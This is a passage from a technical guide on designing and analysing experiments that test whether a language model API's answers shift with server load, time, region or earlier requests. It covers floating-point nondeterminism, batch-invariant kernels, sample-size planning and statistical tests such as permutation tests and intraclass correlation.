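| 1 | 0.501 | 0.4985 |
| 0.1 | 0.510 | 0.485 |
| 0.01 | 0.599 | 0.354 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

At temperature 0 the choice flips, while at temperature 1 the probability falls by a quarter of a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 630,000 answers before the shift and as many after it.

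The shift in this example is realistic. When Yuan and colleagues ran models in BF16 on different hardware and with different batch sizes, the probability of the top token had an average standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Individual shifts can be much larger. At one point where two answers diverged, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run. In the second run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know".

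Rounding changes a probability much less when it is near 0 or 1. At temperature 1, a small shift in d changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times the shift, so a shift of 0.01 changes a probability of 0.5 by 0.0025 but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.0001. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the same pattern in four models on GPUs from Nvidia and Huawei. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably with the other requests in the batch, while those near 0 or 1 varied far less. The shifts were similar in size across all four models, so a model that often produces intermediate probabilities should be more sensitive to load than one whose probabilities are usually near 0 or 1.

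### Why long reasoning makes the differences larger

Yuan and colleagues tested four open-weight models at temperature 0 in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, GPU counts of two and four, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Two of the models write out long reasoning before they answer. The table shows how much the BF16 results varied between set-ups on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME'24 (30 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems).

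| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 (points) | Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 (points) | Average standard deviation of answer length, AIME'24 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 |

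Yuan and colleagues describe the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", but it is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was wider. A standard deviation of 9.15 points across twelve scores means the highest and lowest differed by at least 17.5 points, which on this test means at least six of the 30 problems. Batch size alone could matter as much. On four L40S GPUs, the same model's scores at the three batch sizes had a standard deviation of 13.47 points, so the highest and lowest differed by at least seven problems.

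The small number of problems explains part of this. On MATH500, which has more problems and so more chance for gains and losses to cancel, accuracy varied by only one or two points. The response lengths are not entirely comparable, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

Still, long reasoning probably produces larger differences, because a longer text contains more near ties. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, a text of 100 tokens would have about a 10% chance of at least one flip, and a text of 10,000 tokens would almost certainly have one. After the first flip, the two runs continue from different texts, which can cause far larger differences than rounding error. One run may try algebra while the other lists cases, and only one may reach the right answer. On AIME'24, the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B diverged after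 an average of 46 tokens, with thousands still to come.

More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer. In FP32, a format with 32 bits per number, that model gave identical text for every AIME'24 problem in all twelve set-ups. On MATH500, the share of problems with diverging answers fell from 99.6% to 5.8%. But FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and computes in FP32. It was nearly as stable as full FP32 and used 34% less memory.

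### Deterministic modes and their cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the size of the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds with its normal kernels. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than normal.

Two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer batch-invariant modes. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its mode is still in beta and works on many Nvidia GPUs and some from AMD and Intel. Its developers have checked it on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's mode is off by default, according to its *Deterministic Inference*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which introduced the mode, tested it with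 prompts of different lengths in random batches. For one prompt, 50 trials gave 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS reported an average of 34% for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs, where the time per token rose to between 1.6 and 6.3 times normal in SGLang and between 2.8 and 10.3 times in vLLM. Some of their highest figures come from servers that could not keep up with incoming requests. They were also comparing these modes with their own system, Detent, which took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed instead of changing the kernels, and reports an overhead of 5% to 7%.

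A slow mode is hard to justify on a shared server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a deterministic answer forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. That may change as the kernels improve. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for training and inference and reports minimal loss of speed.

For now, a researcher who needs this guarantee usually has to run an open-weight model, because whoever starts the server chooses the mode. The guarantee also covers only one set-up. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU. A study comparing locations would need the same hardware and software in each place.

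### What temperature 0 and a fixed seed give a tester

If a server uses batch-invariant kernels and its hardware and software stay the same, the same request at temperature 0 should always give the same text. A single changed character therefore shows that something in the system has changed.

On an ordinary API, a change in an answer's text is weak evidence that the model has changed. A tester who compared pairs of the Feynman answers word for word would have found differences in more than 92% of the pairs, even though the model was the same. Scoring the answers instead of comparing their text removes most of these false alarms, but the score can still change when two answers are almost equally likely. Temperature 0 removes the randomness of sampling, so measuring accuracy on a large set of questions takes less compute. But repeating a question a hundred times at temperature 0 mostly measures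 how often rounding changes the answer, not the probability the model assigns to it.

A fixed seed has similar limits. At temperatures above 0, it fixes the random numbers used to pick tokens, but the token probabilities still vary slightly between runs. In the near-tie example, suppose the software picks the first token if a random number between 0 and 1 is below that token's probability. At temperature 1, the shift changes the choice only if the number falls between 0.4985 and 0.501, which happens for 0.25% of seeds. At temperature 0, the same shift always changes the choice. Over thousands of tokens, though, even a seeded run is likely to have at least one changed choice, and the rest of the text can then differ.

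In some software, the random numbers also depend on the batch. LMSYS found that the standard sampling function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, did not give repeatable results under batching, even with a seed. SGLang replaced it with a function that calculates the random numbers from each request's own seed. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 unless the request specifies another, so every repetition of a test would return the same text, even at temperature 1. Giving each repetition a different seed avoids this.

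Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers at a temperature above 0 and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 if a study relies on single answers at temperature 0. They also argue that rounding adds variance to sampled results, so studies in BF16 need more runs. Their data support this only weakly. With 16 runs per problem on AIME'24, the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation across set-ups of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. Sampling alone could produce this much variation. If p is the chance of solving a problem and p(1 − p) averages 0.1 across the 30 problems, the expected standard deviation is √(0.1 / (30 × 16)), or 1.4 points. With 64 runs, the standard deviation was lower in BF16 than in FP32, at 0.37 points against 0.74. Rounding makes it hard to reproduce the exact sampled answers, but these figures do not show that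 it makes their average much less reliable.

### Whether load can shift answers in one direction

Each rounding error follows from a particular order of addition, even though it looks random to a user. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) likewise calls the cause numerical, not stochastic. Server load could therefore produce a regular pattern. Suppose one order of addition always gives A and another always gives B, and the server uses the first for large afternoon batches and the second for small night ones. At temperature 0, a tester would get A every afternoon and B every night. Repeating the question more often would make the pattern look more certain, even though the underlying probabilities had barely changed. On a real server, the pattern would probably be less clean because batches change as other answers start and finish.

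There is no obvious reason why rounding should raise or lower accuracy over many questions. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three loads, from eight requests at a time to all of them at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing the load altered the text of 790 answers but the final answer to only 33 problems. Its accuracy was 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0% from the lightest load to the heaviest. For Llama-3.1-70B, 484 texts and 16 final answers changed, and accuracy was 94.7%, 94.9% and 94.6%. Each model's accuracy varied by no more than 0.3 points, with no common trend as the load increased.

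Changes in other kinds of answer may go more in one direction. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching changes a model's decision to refuse a harmful request. In one study of 14,250 records, batching had no detectable overall effect, though the study could only have detected a change of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Only 31 answers flipped, but 28 of those went from safe to unsafe. A larger comparison of 15 models found the opposite tendency, with 159 flips towards refusal and 81 away from it. So batching does not push all models the same way, but it could still slightly bias a particular model.

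These counts also depend on how responses are scored. When Kadadekar checked 63 apparent flips by hand in another of the studies, only 17 were real changes in behaviour, and many of the rest were refusals worded differently. A direct test of the cause used 55 cases whose score had changed before. The score changed again in 22 cases with vLLM's normal kernels and in none with batch-invariant kernels.

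Rounding is therefore a plausible cause when a single answer flips at temperature 0, or when the score on a few long reasoning problems changes by several points. It is unlikely to shift the average over hundreds of short questions by several points, as some claims of daily or weekly rhythms would require. A shift of that size would more likely come from something else that varies with server load, such as the provider switching at busy times to a more heavily quantised copy of the model (one that stores its weights with fewer bits).

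## Designing the test: questions, conditions and number of repetitions

A tester needs enough answers to detect a shift too large for rounding to explain, and a design that separates the effects of time, location and earlier requests so that the shift can be traced to its source. The tester should settle the design before collecting answers, so that the results cannot influence it. Lin recommends registering the plan in advance, because model answers are so easy to collect that a researcher can try many prompts and settings and report only those that worked.

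### Choosing the questions

A question that the model almost always answers the same way is poor at detecting change. Suppose something in the system raises the logit of answer A by 0.5 relative to B. If A had a probability of 50%, it rises to 62%. From 70% it rises to 79%, but from 95% it rises only to 97%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 250 answers per condition if A starts at 50%, 330 if it starts at 70% and 1,700 if it starts at 95%. The main set should therefore consist of questions whose most common answer has a probability of roughly 50% to 80%.

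A pilot with 20 answers per question is enough to find candidate questions, but an even split may be an accident. If the model answers A ten times out of 20, the true probability could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. An even split may also come from ambiguous wording, if the model reads the question one way in half its answers and another way in the rest. A shift on such a question would be hard to interpret, so it is worth reading some of the answers to check for ambiguity. The pilot should not serve as the baseline for the main study, because questions chosen for their balanced pilot answers tend to look less balanced when asked again, and a tester could mistake this for a change in the model.

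The questions should also differ in subject. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times what the usual formula gave.

A few near-ties are worth adding because a tiny change in the system can flip their answers at temperature 0. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these prompts border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. To find them, they send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one first word. Of 131 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model), between 73% and 78% had at least one border input, depending on how thorough the search was. Near-ties for one model are rarely near-ties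 for another, so each model needs its own search.

Using several prompts whose top two tokens are nearly tied works better than repeating one such prompt. In tests on nine open-weight models, sampling five prompts ten times each detected changes better than sampling one prompt 50 times. Chauvin and colleagues settled on three answers per prompt, which they compared with 50 earlier answers to the same prompt, averaging over five prompts. Three answers to a single prompt would be weak evidence, because if two tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, all three answers agree 25% of the time. Ten answers all agree only 0.2% of the time.

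Rounding alone can change the model's answer when two answers are nearly tied, so a change on these questions does not show that answers to ordinary questions changed. The tester should report the near-tie results separately from the main set.

### Fixing the answer format and the scoring rule

The tester should request answers that a short program can score, such as a single letter. The scoring rule also has to cover refusals, answers such as "both", and answers cut off at the length limit. For each question, the tester can use the pilot to find the most common answer and then measure how often the model gives it. If the tester keeps the full text of every answer, they can correct a faulty rule later and rescore everything.

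Lowering the temperature to reduce random scatter changes the quantity under study. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions of a true-or-false test. Its expected score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. A better way to reduce scatter is to read the probability of the answer token directly, if the API returns it and the model answers without reasoning first.

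Some answers are too long to score with a simple rule, so researchers often have another language model score them. The scores from this second model, the judge, also vary, and the judge may change over time. The tester should therefore store all the answers first, then have one version of the judge score them together, in random order and without labels for time or place. Scoring some answers several times shows how much the judge's scores vary.

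In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with the 91 parts of the 2026 international physics and chemistry olympiads. Six judges each scored the same stored Gemini 3.5 Flash answers three times. Depending on the judge, all three scores were identical for 90.1% to 96.7% of the parts, leaving three to nine parts with differing scores. In a separate experiment, the model wrote new answers each time. The table shows how much the total score varied when Gemini 3.5 Flash judged its own answers.

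| What was repeated | Standard deviation, physics (out of 30) | Standard deviation, chemistry (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring only | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Answering and scoring | 1.00 | 0.92 |

These figures suggest that the judge caused none of the variance in physics and about 30% of it in chemistry (0.52² / 0.92²). These estimates are rough because standard deviations from so few repeats are imprecise. The paper reports three repeats for the second experiment in one place and five in another. With the same judge, the standard deviations for GPT-5.5 were 0.00 in physics and 0.80 in chemistry, and for Claude Opus 4.7 they were 1.32 and 2.64.

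Changing the judge can affect scores more than repeating the scoring does. Among the four judges that saw the original exam pages, the average physics score for the same answers ranged from 28.25 to 29.75. A tester who switched judges halfway through a study could therefore see scores change by 1.5 points even if the answers stayed the same.

### Separating time, location and earlier requests

To test for an effect of time, the tester can send requests four times a day, for example at 02:00, 08:00, 14:00 and 20:00 UTC, for at least a full week. Tschisgale and Wulff note that demand peaks in working hours and falls at night and at weekends, so the daily pattern may differ between a Wednesday and a Sunday. Testing four times a day can still miss a short dip between requests. Tschisgale and Wulff sampled every three hours.

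Location can mean where the tester's computer sends the request from or where the servers process it, which some providers let users choose through regional endpoints. If a tester in Frankfurt uses a European endpoint and a colleague in Virginia uses an American one, a difference between their answers could come from either factor. Sending requests from both places to both endpoints separates the two effects. All the requests should use accounts with the same settings and service tier.

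To test whether earlier requests affect later answers, the tester does the code-word check and compares the answer to a fresh request with the answer to one that follows several unrelated requests. The tester sends every request separately.

In a long study, an account will usually have sent other requests shortly before each test question, and these could affect the answer. One way to check for this is to use two accounts, one that sends only test questions and one that sends five unrelated requests before each test question. The accounts should swap roles every day so that a difference between the accounts themselves is not mistaken for an effect of earlier requests.

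A tester can study these factors together in a factorial design, where every combination of conditions occurs equally often and each answer contributes to every comparison. For example, the tester can add client location as a second factor without sending more requests by halving the number of repetitions in each combination. Each location and each endpoint then has as many answers as before.

### Mixing the conditions in random order

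Suppose a tester collects all the European answers in one week and all the American answers in the next. Between the two weeks, the provider changes the model, and the probability of A falls from 70% to 60%. The regions' results differ by ten percentage points, although location had no effect. If the tester had alternated between regions throughout, both would have averaged 65%.

The tester should send every combination of question, region and history in every time slot, and shuffle the order each time. Shuffling prevents one question from always following another. The tester should also spread the requests over the slot, because identical requests sent at once may be processed in the same batch and even have the same rounding errors. The program should save the planned order and the actual sending times.

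### A comparison that should find nothing and one that should find something

An A/A test compares two sets of answers collected under the same condition. The tester can run two computers in each region, labelled a and b, and divide the repetitions equally between them. If the computers labelled a get different answers from those labelled b, the fault is probably in the set-up or the analysis. Randomly splitting the answers from one computer would check the analysis but not the equipment.

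An A/A test will sometimes report a difference by chance. With 30 questions and a 5% significance level, one or two false alarms are likely, but five or more would occur less than 2% of the time. If five or more do occur, the method is producing too many, and the tester should find out why before trusting any difference between regions.

The tester also needs a positive control, a deliberate change that the test must detect, such as a false date in the prompt. If the test misses it, the program may have sent the wrong questions or mislabelled the answers. The change should be about as large as the smallest one that matters, since a test that detects a huge change may still miss small ones.

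Temperature is convenient for this because its effect is easy to calculate. If an answer has a 70% probability at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.85 raises that probability to 73%. For models that do not accept a temperature setting, the tester can use an older snapshot or add a sentence to the prompt, and measure the size of the effect in the pilot.

With open-weight models, a tester can change the weights in small increments. Chauvin and colleagues made versions with between one and 4,096 steps of extra training, and others with random noise added to the weights or some weights removed. A series like this shows how small a change the test can detect.

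### Recording failed requests

Some requests will fail or return something other than an answer, and leaving them out can create a false difference between conditions. Suppose the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time in every region, but its B answers involve longer reasoning. In one region, the servers are slower and a fifth of the B answers time out. If the tester drops them, the share of A in that region becomes 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.24) = 74.5%. Retrying until an answer arrives gives the same biased result, because the retries also time out more often when the answer would have been B.

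Zhao and colleagues used a similar rule, retrying empty or incomplete responses up to five times and keeping the first valid one. This is reasonable when the goal is to measure what the model can do, but a stability test should record every attempt. Many programming libraries retry automatically, so the tester should turn this off or make sure the retries are logged.

Rate limits are a milder problem because they usually do not depend on the answer. Chauvin and colleagues sometimes reached OpenRouter's limits and retried after a random delay that grew with each attempt. But a long delay can move a request out of its time slot, so the log should include the times of both the first and final attempts.

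A refusal is a valid response and should count as a separate kind of answer. Some services switch to a fallback model when the requested one is busy or declines to answer, so the tester should save the model name returned with each response and treat an answer from a different model as a failure of the requested one. The tester should also report the failure rate under each condition as a result. If the rate differs between regions, the tester can calculate how much the missing answers could have changed the main result.

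### A plan with 9,600 requests

Suppose a tester has 30 questions, 4 time slots, 2 regional endpoints and 2 histories (fresh or after other requests), with 20 repetitions of each combination:

30 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 20 = 9,600 requests

The client location stays the same throughout. The tester can send one repetition of everything each day for 20 days, with 120 requests in each daily time slot. A 21st day would add 480 requests and complete three weeks, so each day of the week would count equally.

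Each question has 4 × 2 × 20 = 160 answers from each region. The smallest difference between two percentages that a test can reliably detect is approximately

δ = (z₁ + z₂) × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the probability of the answer and n is the number of answers under each condition. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. With p = 0.70 and n = 160, δ = 2.80 × √(0.42 / 160) = 0.143, or about 14 percentage points. Pooling all 30 questions gives 4,800 answers per region and lowers δ to 2.6 points.

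| Comparison | Smallest detectable shift, one question (points) | Smallest detectable shift, all questions pooled (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One region with the other | 14 | 2.6 |
| Fresh requests with requests after others | 14 | 2.6 |
| One time slot with another | 20 | 3.7 |
| The difference between regions for fresh requests with that for requests after others | 29 | 5.2 |

The last row is an interaction, in which location matters more under one history than under the other. The smallest detectable interaction is twice as large as the smallest detectable simple difference between regions, so a study of this size could easily miss a modest interaction.

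The pooled test can miss shifts that cancel out. If one region raised the probability of the chosen answer by ten points for half the questions and lowered it by ten for the rest, the average would not change. A ten-point shift is also too small to detect reliably in a single question, but about half of the 30 questions would still show a significant difference, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The tester should plan to examine both the average and the individual questions. Limiting the chance of any false alarm across all 30 questions to 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the smallest detectable shift for a single question to about 20 points.

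The cost depends mostly on how much the model writes. The endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored cost an average of $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, with 200 input tokens per request, the plan costs about $0.84 if each answer is 10 tokens long and $12 if each is 1,000 tokens long. With a more expensive model, priced at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the totals would be $12 and $250. A positive control with 160 answers per question increases the cost by half. Putting five other requests before half of the test questions adds 24,000 requests, which cost little if the model's answers are brief.

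The tester should decide in advance when to stop. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant difference produces many false alarms. Lin suggests instead continuing until the estimate reaches a chosen precision, whatever its value. In a study of time, data collection should also end with a complete week.

### When more questions help more than more repetitions

Repeating each question more often makes its result more precise, while adding questions shows whether the result applies beyond the ones in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that if a tester cares only about a specific set of questions, the only noise that matters is the random scatter of the answers. The average for a fixed set is therefore about as precise with 30 questions and 160 answers to each per region as with 60 questions and 80 answers to each.

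A claim about questions in general also has to allow for the choice of questions, because a change may affect some more than others. Miller gives a formula that covers this. For a comparison between two regions it becomes

δ = 2.80 × √((ω² + 2p(1 − p) / K) / q)

where q is the number of questions, K is the number of answers to each question per region, and ω is the standard deviation of the true shift from one question to another. Repetitions reduce only the second term inside the brackets, while more questions reduce both. If ω is 5 points, the plan above can detect an average shift of 3.7 points. Doubling the repetitions to 40 lowers this to 3.2 points but takes 19,200 requests. Using 60 questions with 10 repetitions also lowers it to 3.2 points and still takes only 9,600. With 30 questions, no number of repetitions could bring it below 2.6.

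Guidance for ordinary benchmarks can suggest too few repetitions for a stability test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot with 100 questions and 10 runs. It applies Miller's rule that further repetitions stop being useful once the scatter left in each question's average is small compared with the differences between questions. This rule works for estimating a single score, but a stability test asks the same questions under both conditions, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The remaining scatter should instead be compared with ω, which may be much smaller than the differences between questions, so more repetitions can still be worthwhile.

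*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how much the required number of runs can vary. In Żatuchin's studies of which brands models recommend, one or two runs were enough to distinguish reliably between 250 different questions. For five versions of a single question, even five runs gave poor reliability, and the estimate was too uncertain to say how many would be enough. Żatuchin withdrew his earlier fixed run counts because they came from synthetic data, and now recommends basing the number on a pilot. His company uses the method in a commercial product.

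### Why repetitions within one minute cannot replace different days

Twenty answers collected within a minute share the same software version, nearly the same server load and any date that the provider adds. They show precisely how the model answered in that minute, but not how much its answers vary from day to day. Lin therefore advises planning the sample size around the number of independent units, not the total number of answers. In a study of time, the independent unit is a separate occasion, such as one morning.

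Żatuchin also warns against treating repeated answers as independent, partly because each token depends on the ones before it. That reason is weak because dependence within an answer does not make separate answers depend on each other. A better reason is that answers share conditions, such as the day they were collected.

Suppose the probability of an answer varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to the time of day. With 20 days of data, this variation raises the smallest detectable difference between two time slots from 3.7 points to 4.6. If the same number of answers came from a single day, the smallest detectable difference would be about 12 points, because the study would contain only one morning and one evening. Collecting more answers that day could not bring it below 11.9 points.

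## Analysing the answers: scatter, real change and evidence of no change

A fixed model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so a difference between two conditions means little until the tester knows how much answers vary within each condition. Suppose a tester asks the same question 100 times in the morning and 100 times in the evening, and the model answers A 62 times in the morning and 71 in the evening. The tester needs to know whether the scatter within each condition could alone produce a gap of nine, and how large a real change would still fit the data.

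### Agreement within and between conditions

Many studies report how often the answers from two runs match. This rate should be compared with the rate expected if nothing has changed, which is the sum of the squared answer probabilities, Σpᵢ². For the earlier 70/30 split, the expected rate is 58%, so an observed rate of 58% would be no sign of instability. If the model answers A 95% of the time, the expected rate is 90.5%, and an observed rate of 58% would be strong evidence of a change.

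The tester can estimate this baseline by comparing all pairs of answers from the same condition. In the example, 52.4% of the morning pairs match and 58.4% of the evening pairs, an average of 55.4%. Pairs with one morning and one evening answer match 55.0% of the time, which is almost the same. If p and q are the distributions under the two conditions, then

Σpᵢ² + Σqᵢ² − 2Σpᵢqᵢ = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The right-hand side is zero only if the distributions are identical, so any real change makes the match rate between conditions lower than the average match rate within them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that small samples of long text may contain no exact matches. For such text they use Maximum Mean Discrepancy, which can also count partial matches.

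The baseline has to come from the same questions. Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, gave DeepSeek-V3 the same 44 questions about a published paper eight times, each time in a new chat. They scored how much the answers overlapped in topic, with higher scores meaning more overlap. Repeated answers averaged 0.750 for questions that asked for a description and 0.551 for those that asked for an explanation. Answers from two different models to a descriptive question averaged 0.666. A single cut-off for "similar enough" would have been misleading, because DeepSeek's repeated explanations were less alike than two different models' descriptions.

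### Testing for a difference

The usual test for two percentages divides the difference by its standard error, which is the amount it typically varies by chance:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of A under the two conditions, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers, and p is the share of A in all the answers combined. In the example, p is 0.665 and the standard error is 0.0667, so z = 0.09 / 0.0667 ≈ 1.35. If the true probability of A were the same at both times, a gap at least this large would occur about 18% of the time. This p-value of 0.18 is well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

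A chi-square test does the same job for any fixed number of answers and conditions. It compares each observed count O with the count E that the tester would expect if the condition made no difference:

χ² = Σ(O − E)² / E

In the example, the expected counts at each time are 66.5 answers of A and 33.5 of B. This gives χ² = 1.82, which equals z² and so gives the same p-value. With more possible answers or conditions, the tester looks up χ² with (possible answers − 1) × (conditions − 1) degrees of freedom. When expected counts fall below about five, the test becomes unreliable, and the tester should merge rare answers or use the permutation test described below.

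### Measuring the size of a difference

A p-value depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the change. With 620 of 1,000 and 710 of 1,000, the gap is still nine points, but the p-value falls below 0.0001. The tester should therefore also report an effect size, and a convenient one is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|

TV is the share of probability that has moved from some answers to others. Suppose A, B and refusals have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% in the morning and 50%, 30% and 20% in the evening. Ten percentage points have moved from A to refusals, so TV is 0.10. With only two possible answers, TV is the size of the change in either answer's probability. Gao and colleagues test a statistic called L1, which is the same sum without the factor of ½.

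Scatter alone makes the observed distance greater than zero. If a model's probability of answering A stays at 0.7, the share of A answers in two sets of 100 will differ by about five points on average. If the model instead chooses among ten answers with equal probability, the average distance between two such sets is about 17 points. An observed distance is therefore informative only when compared with the distance that an unchanged model would produce.

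### The permutation test

A permutation test finds that distance by shuffling the data. If the time of day has no effect, the labels "morning" and "evening" are arbitrary, and the tester could have attached them to the answers in any order.

1. Calculate the distance between the morning and evening answers.
2. Shuffle the labels among all 200 answers, keeping 100 of each.
3. Calculate the distance again with the shuffled labels.
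4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 9,999 shuffles.
5. Count the shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

In the example, about 23% of shuffles produce a gap of nine or more. The z test gave 18% because it approximates whole-number counts with a smooth curve. With several questions, the tester shuffles the labels separately within each question and adds up the distances. This single test for the whole set can detect shifts in opposite directions that would cancel out in an average.

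A tester who can collect more answers cheaply can instead use a method described by Gao and colleagues, drawing many pairs of samples from the reference condition and measuring how far apart the two samples in each pair are. Permutation needs no extra answers but may be slightly less likely to detect a real change.

Shuffling single answers is wrong when answers from the same occasion are related. In the earlier example, the probability of A averaged 70% but varied between occasions with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 120 answers on each occasion, a test that treats every answer as independent reports a false difference about 11% of the time instead of 5%. With 1,000 answers, this rises to about 39%, because the extra answers measure each occasion's deviation from the average more precisely.

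The solution is to shuffle whole blocks of answers. For each day, the tester tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the labels of the morning and evening sets. This keeps all the answers from one morning together, and slow changes from day to day affect both labels equally. Five days allow only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements. Swapping the labels on every day always gives the same distance as the real arrangement, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. The test needs at least six days to reach the 5% level, and 20 days allow more than a million arrangements.

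### Dividing the variance between questions, conditions and repetitions

Answers in a stability test vary because the questions differ, because the conditions may differ, and because the model samples a new answer each time. To see how much each source contributes, the tester can score every answer as 1 if it is A and 0 otherwise. If question i has probability pᵢ and the average over all questions is p, then

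p(1 − p) = (variance of pᵢ between questions) + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

The last term is the scatter between repetitions. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* how to estimate both parts from R repetitions. The repetition part is the average of R/(R − 1) × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ), where p̂ᵢ is the observed share of A. The question part is the variance of the observed shares minus the repetition part divided by R. The subtraction is necessary because the observed shares would differ slightly by chance even if all questions had the same probability of A.

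A condition such as time of day adds a third part. Suppose the average probability is 90% for half the questions and 50% for the other half, and every probability is five points higher in the morning than in the evening.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.0400 | 19.0% |
| Time of day | 0.0006 | 0.3% |
| Repetitions | 0.1694 | 80.7% |

The time of day accounts for only 0.3% of the variance, but a five-point shift could matter a great deal to a study. Shares of variance make conditions look less important than they are, so the tester should report the shift in percentage points. If the morning instead raised half the probabilities and lowered the other half, the same small variance would appear as an interaction between question and time.

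The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance that lies between groups, here questions:

ICC = (variance between questions) / (variance between questions + variance between repetitions)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is near 1 when repeated answers to a question vary little compared with the differences between questions. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems at a low temperature and found a median ICC of 0.744. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed or failed all five times.

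They also show why pooling all the runs into one percentage gives the wrong interval. The pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, since five runs on one problem say little about other problems. For a claim about the same 99 problems it was about twice as wide as necessary, because it treated differences in difficulty as random scatter. In a stability test, pooling could hide a real change, so the tester should calculate the difference for each question and then average these differences. With q questions and K answers to each under each condition, the standard error of the average is

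SE = (1/q) × √(Σ 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K)

### Forecasts by simulated finance chiefs

In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) got very consistent answers when they repeated the same prompt. They asked GPT-5.4 to answer as the chief financial officer (CFO) of a specific company on a specific date, and to rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They wrote one prompt for each of 6,075 real survey responses from 2002 to 2025 and sent each prompt three times. Differences between survey observations accounted for about 96% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between repeated calls for only about 4%. The three ratings for a prompt had an average standard deviation of 2.22 points.

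These figures show that repeated calls gave nearly the same forecasts, but not that the forecasts were stable over time, because all the figures came from a single set of runs that began on 21 April 2026. If the model had rated every company five points lower in May, the ICC within each month would still have been 0.96. Graham and colleagues make a similar point. They used an alias and expect a later run to give different numbers.

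A later run could also differ because its prompts could change. When a CFO had answered earlier surveys, the prompt included the model's own previous forecasts for that CFO, so new forecasts for the early years would change the prompts for later years. The three repeated calls do not capture this variation because they all used the same prompt.

The 96% also depends on how much the survey observations differed. If the repeated calls had varied just as much but the spread between observations had been a third as large, the ICC would have been about 0.72. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance came from repetition. An ICC from one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to another set.

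The ICC can also describe answers from the same occasion. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses it to calculate how many independent answers N related ones are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ICC)

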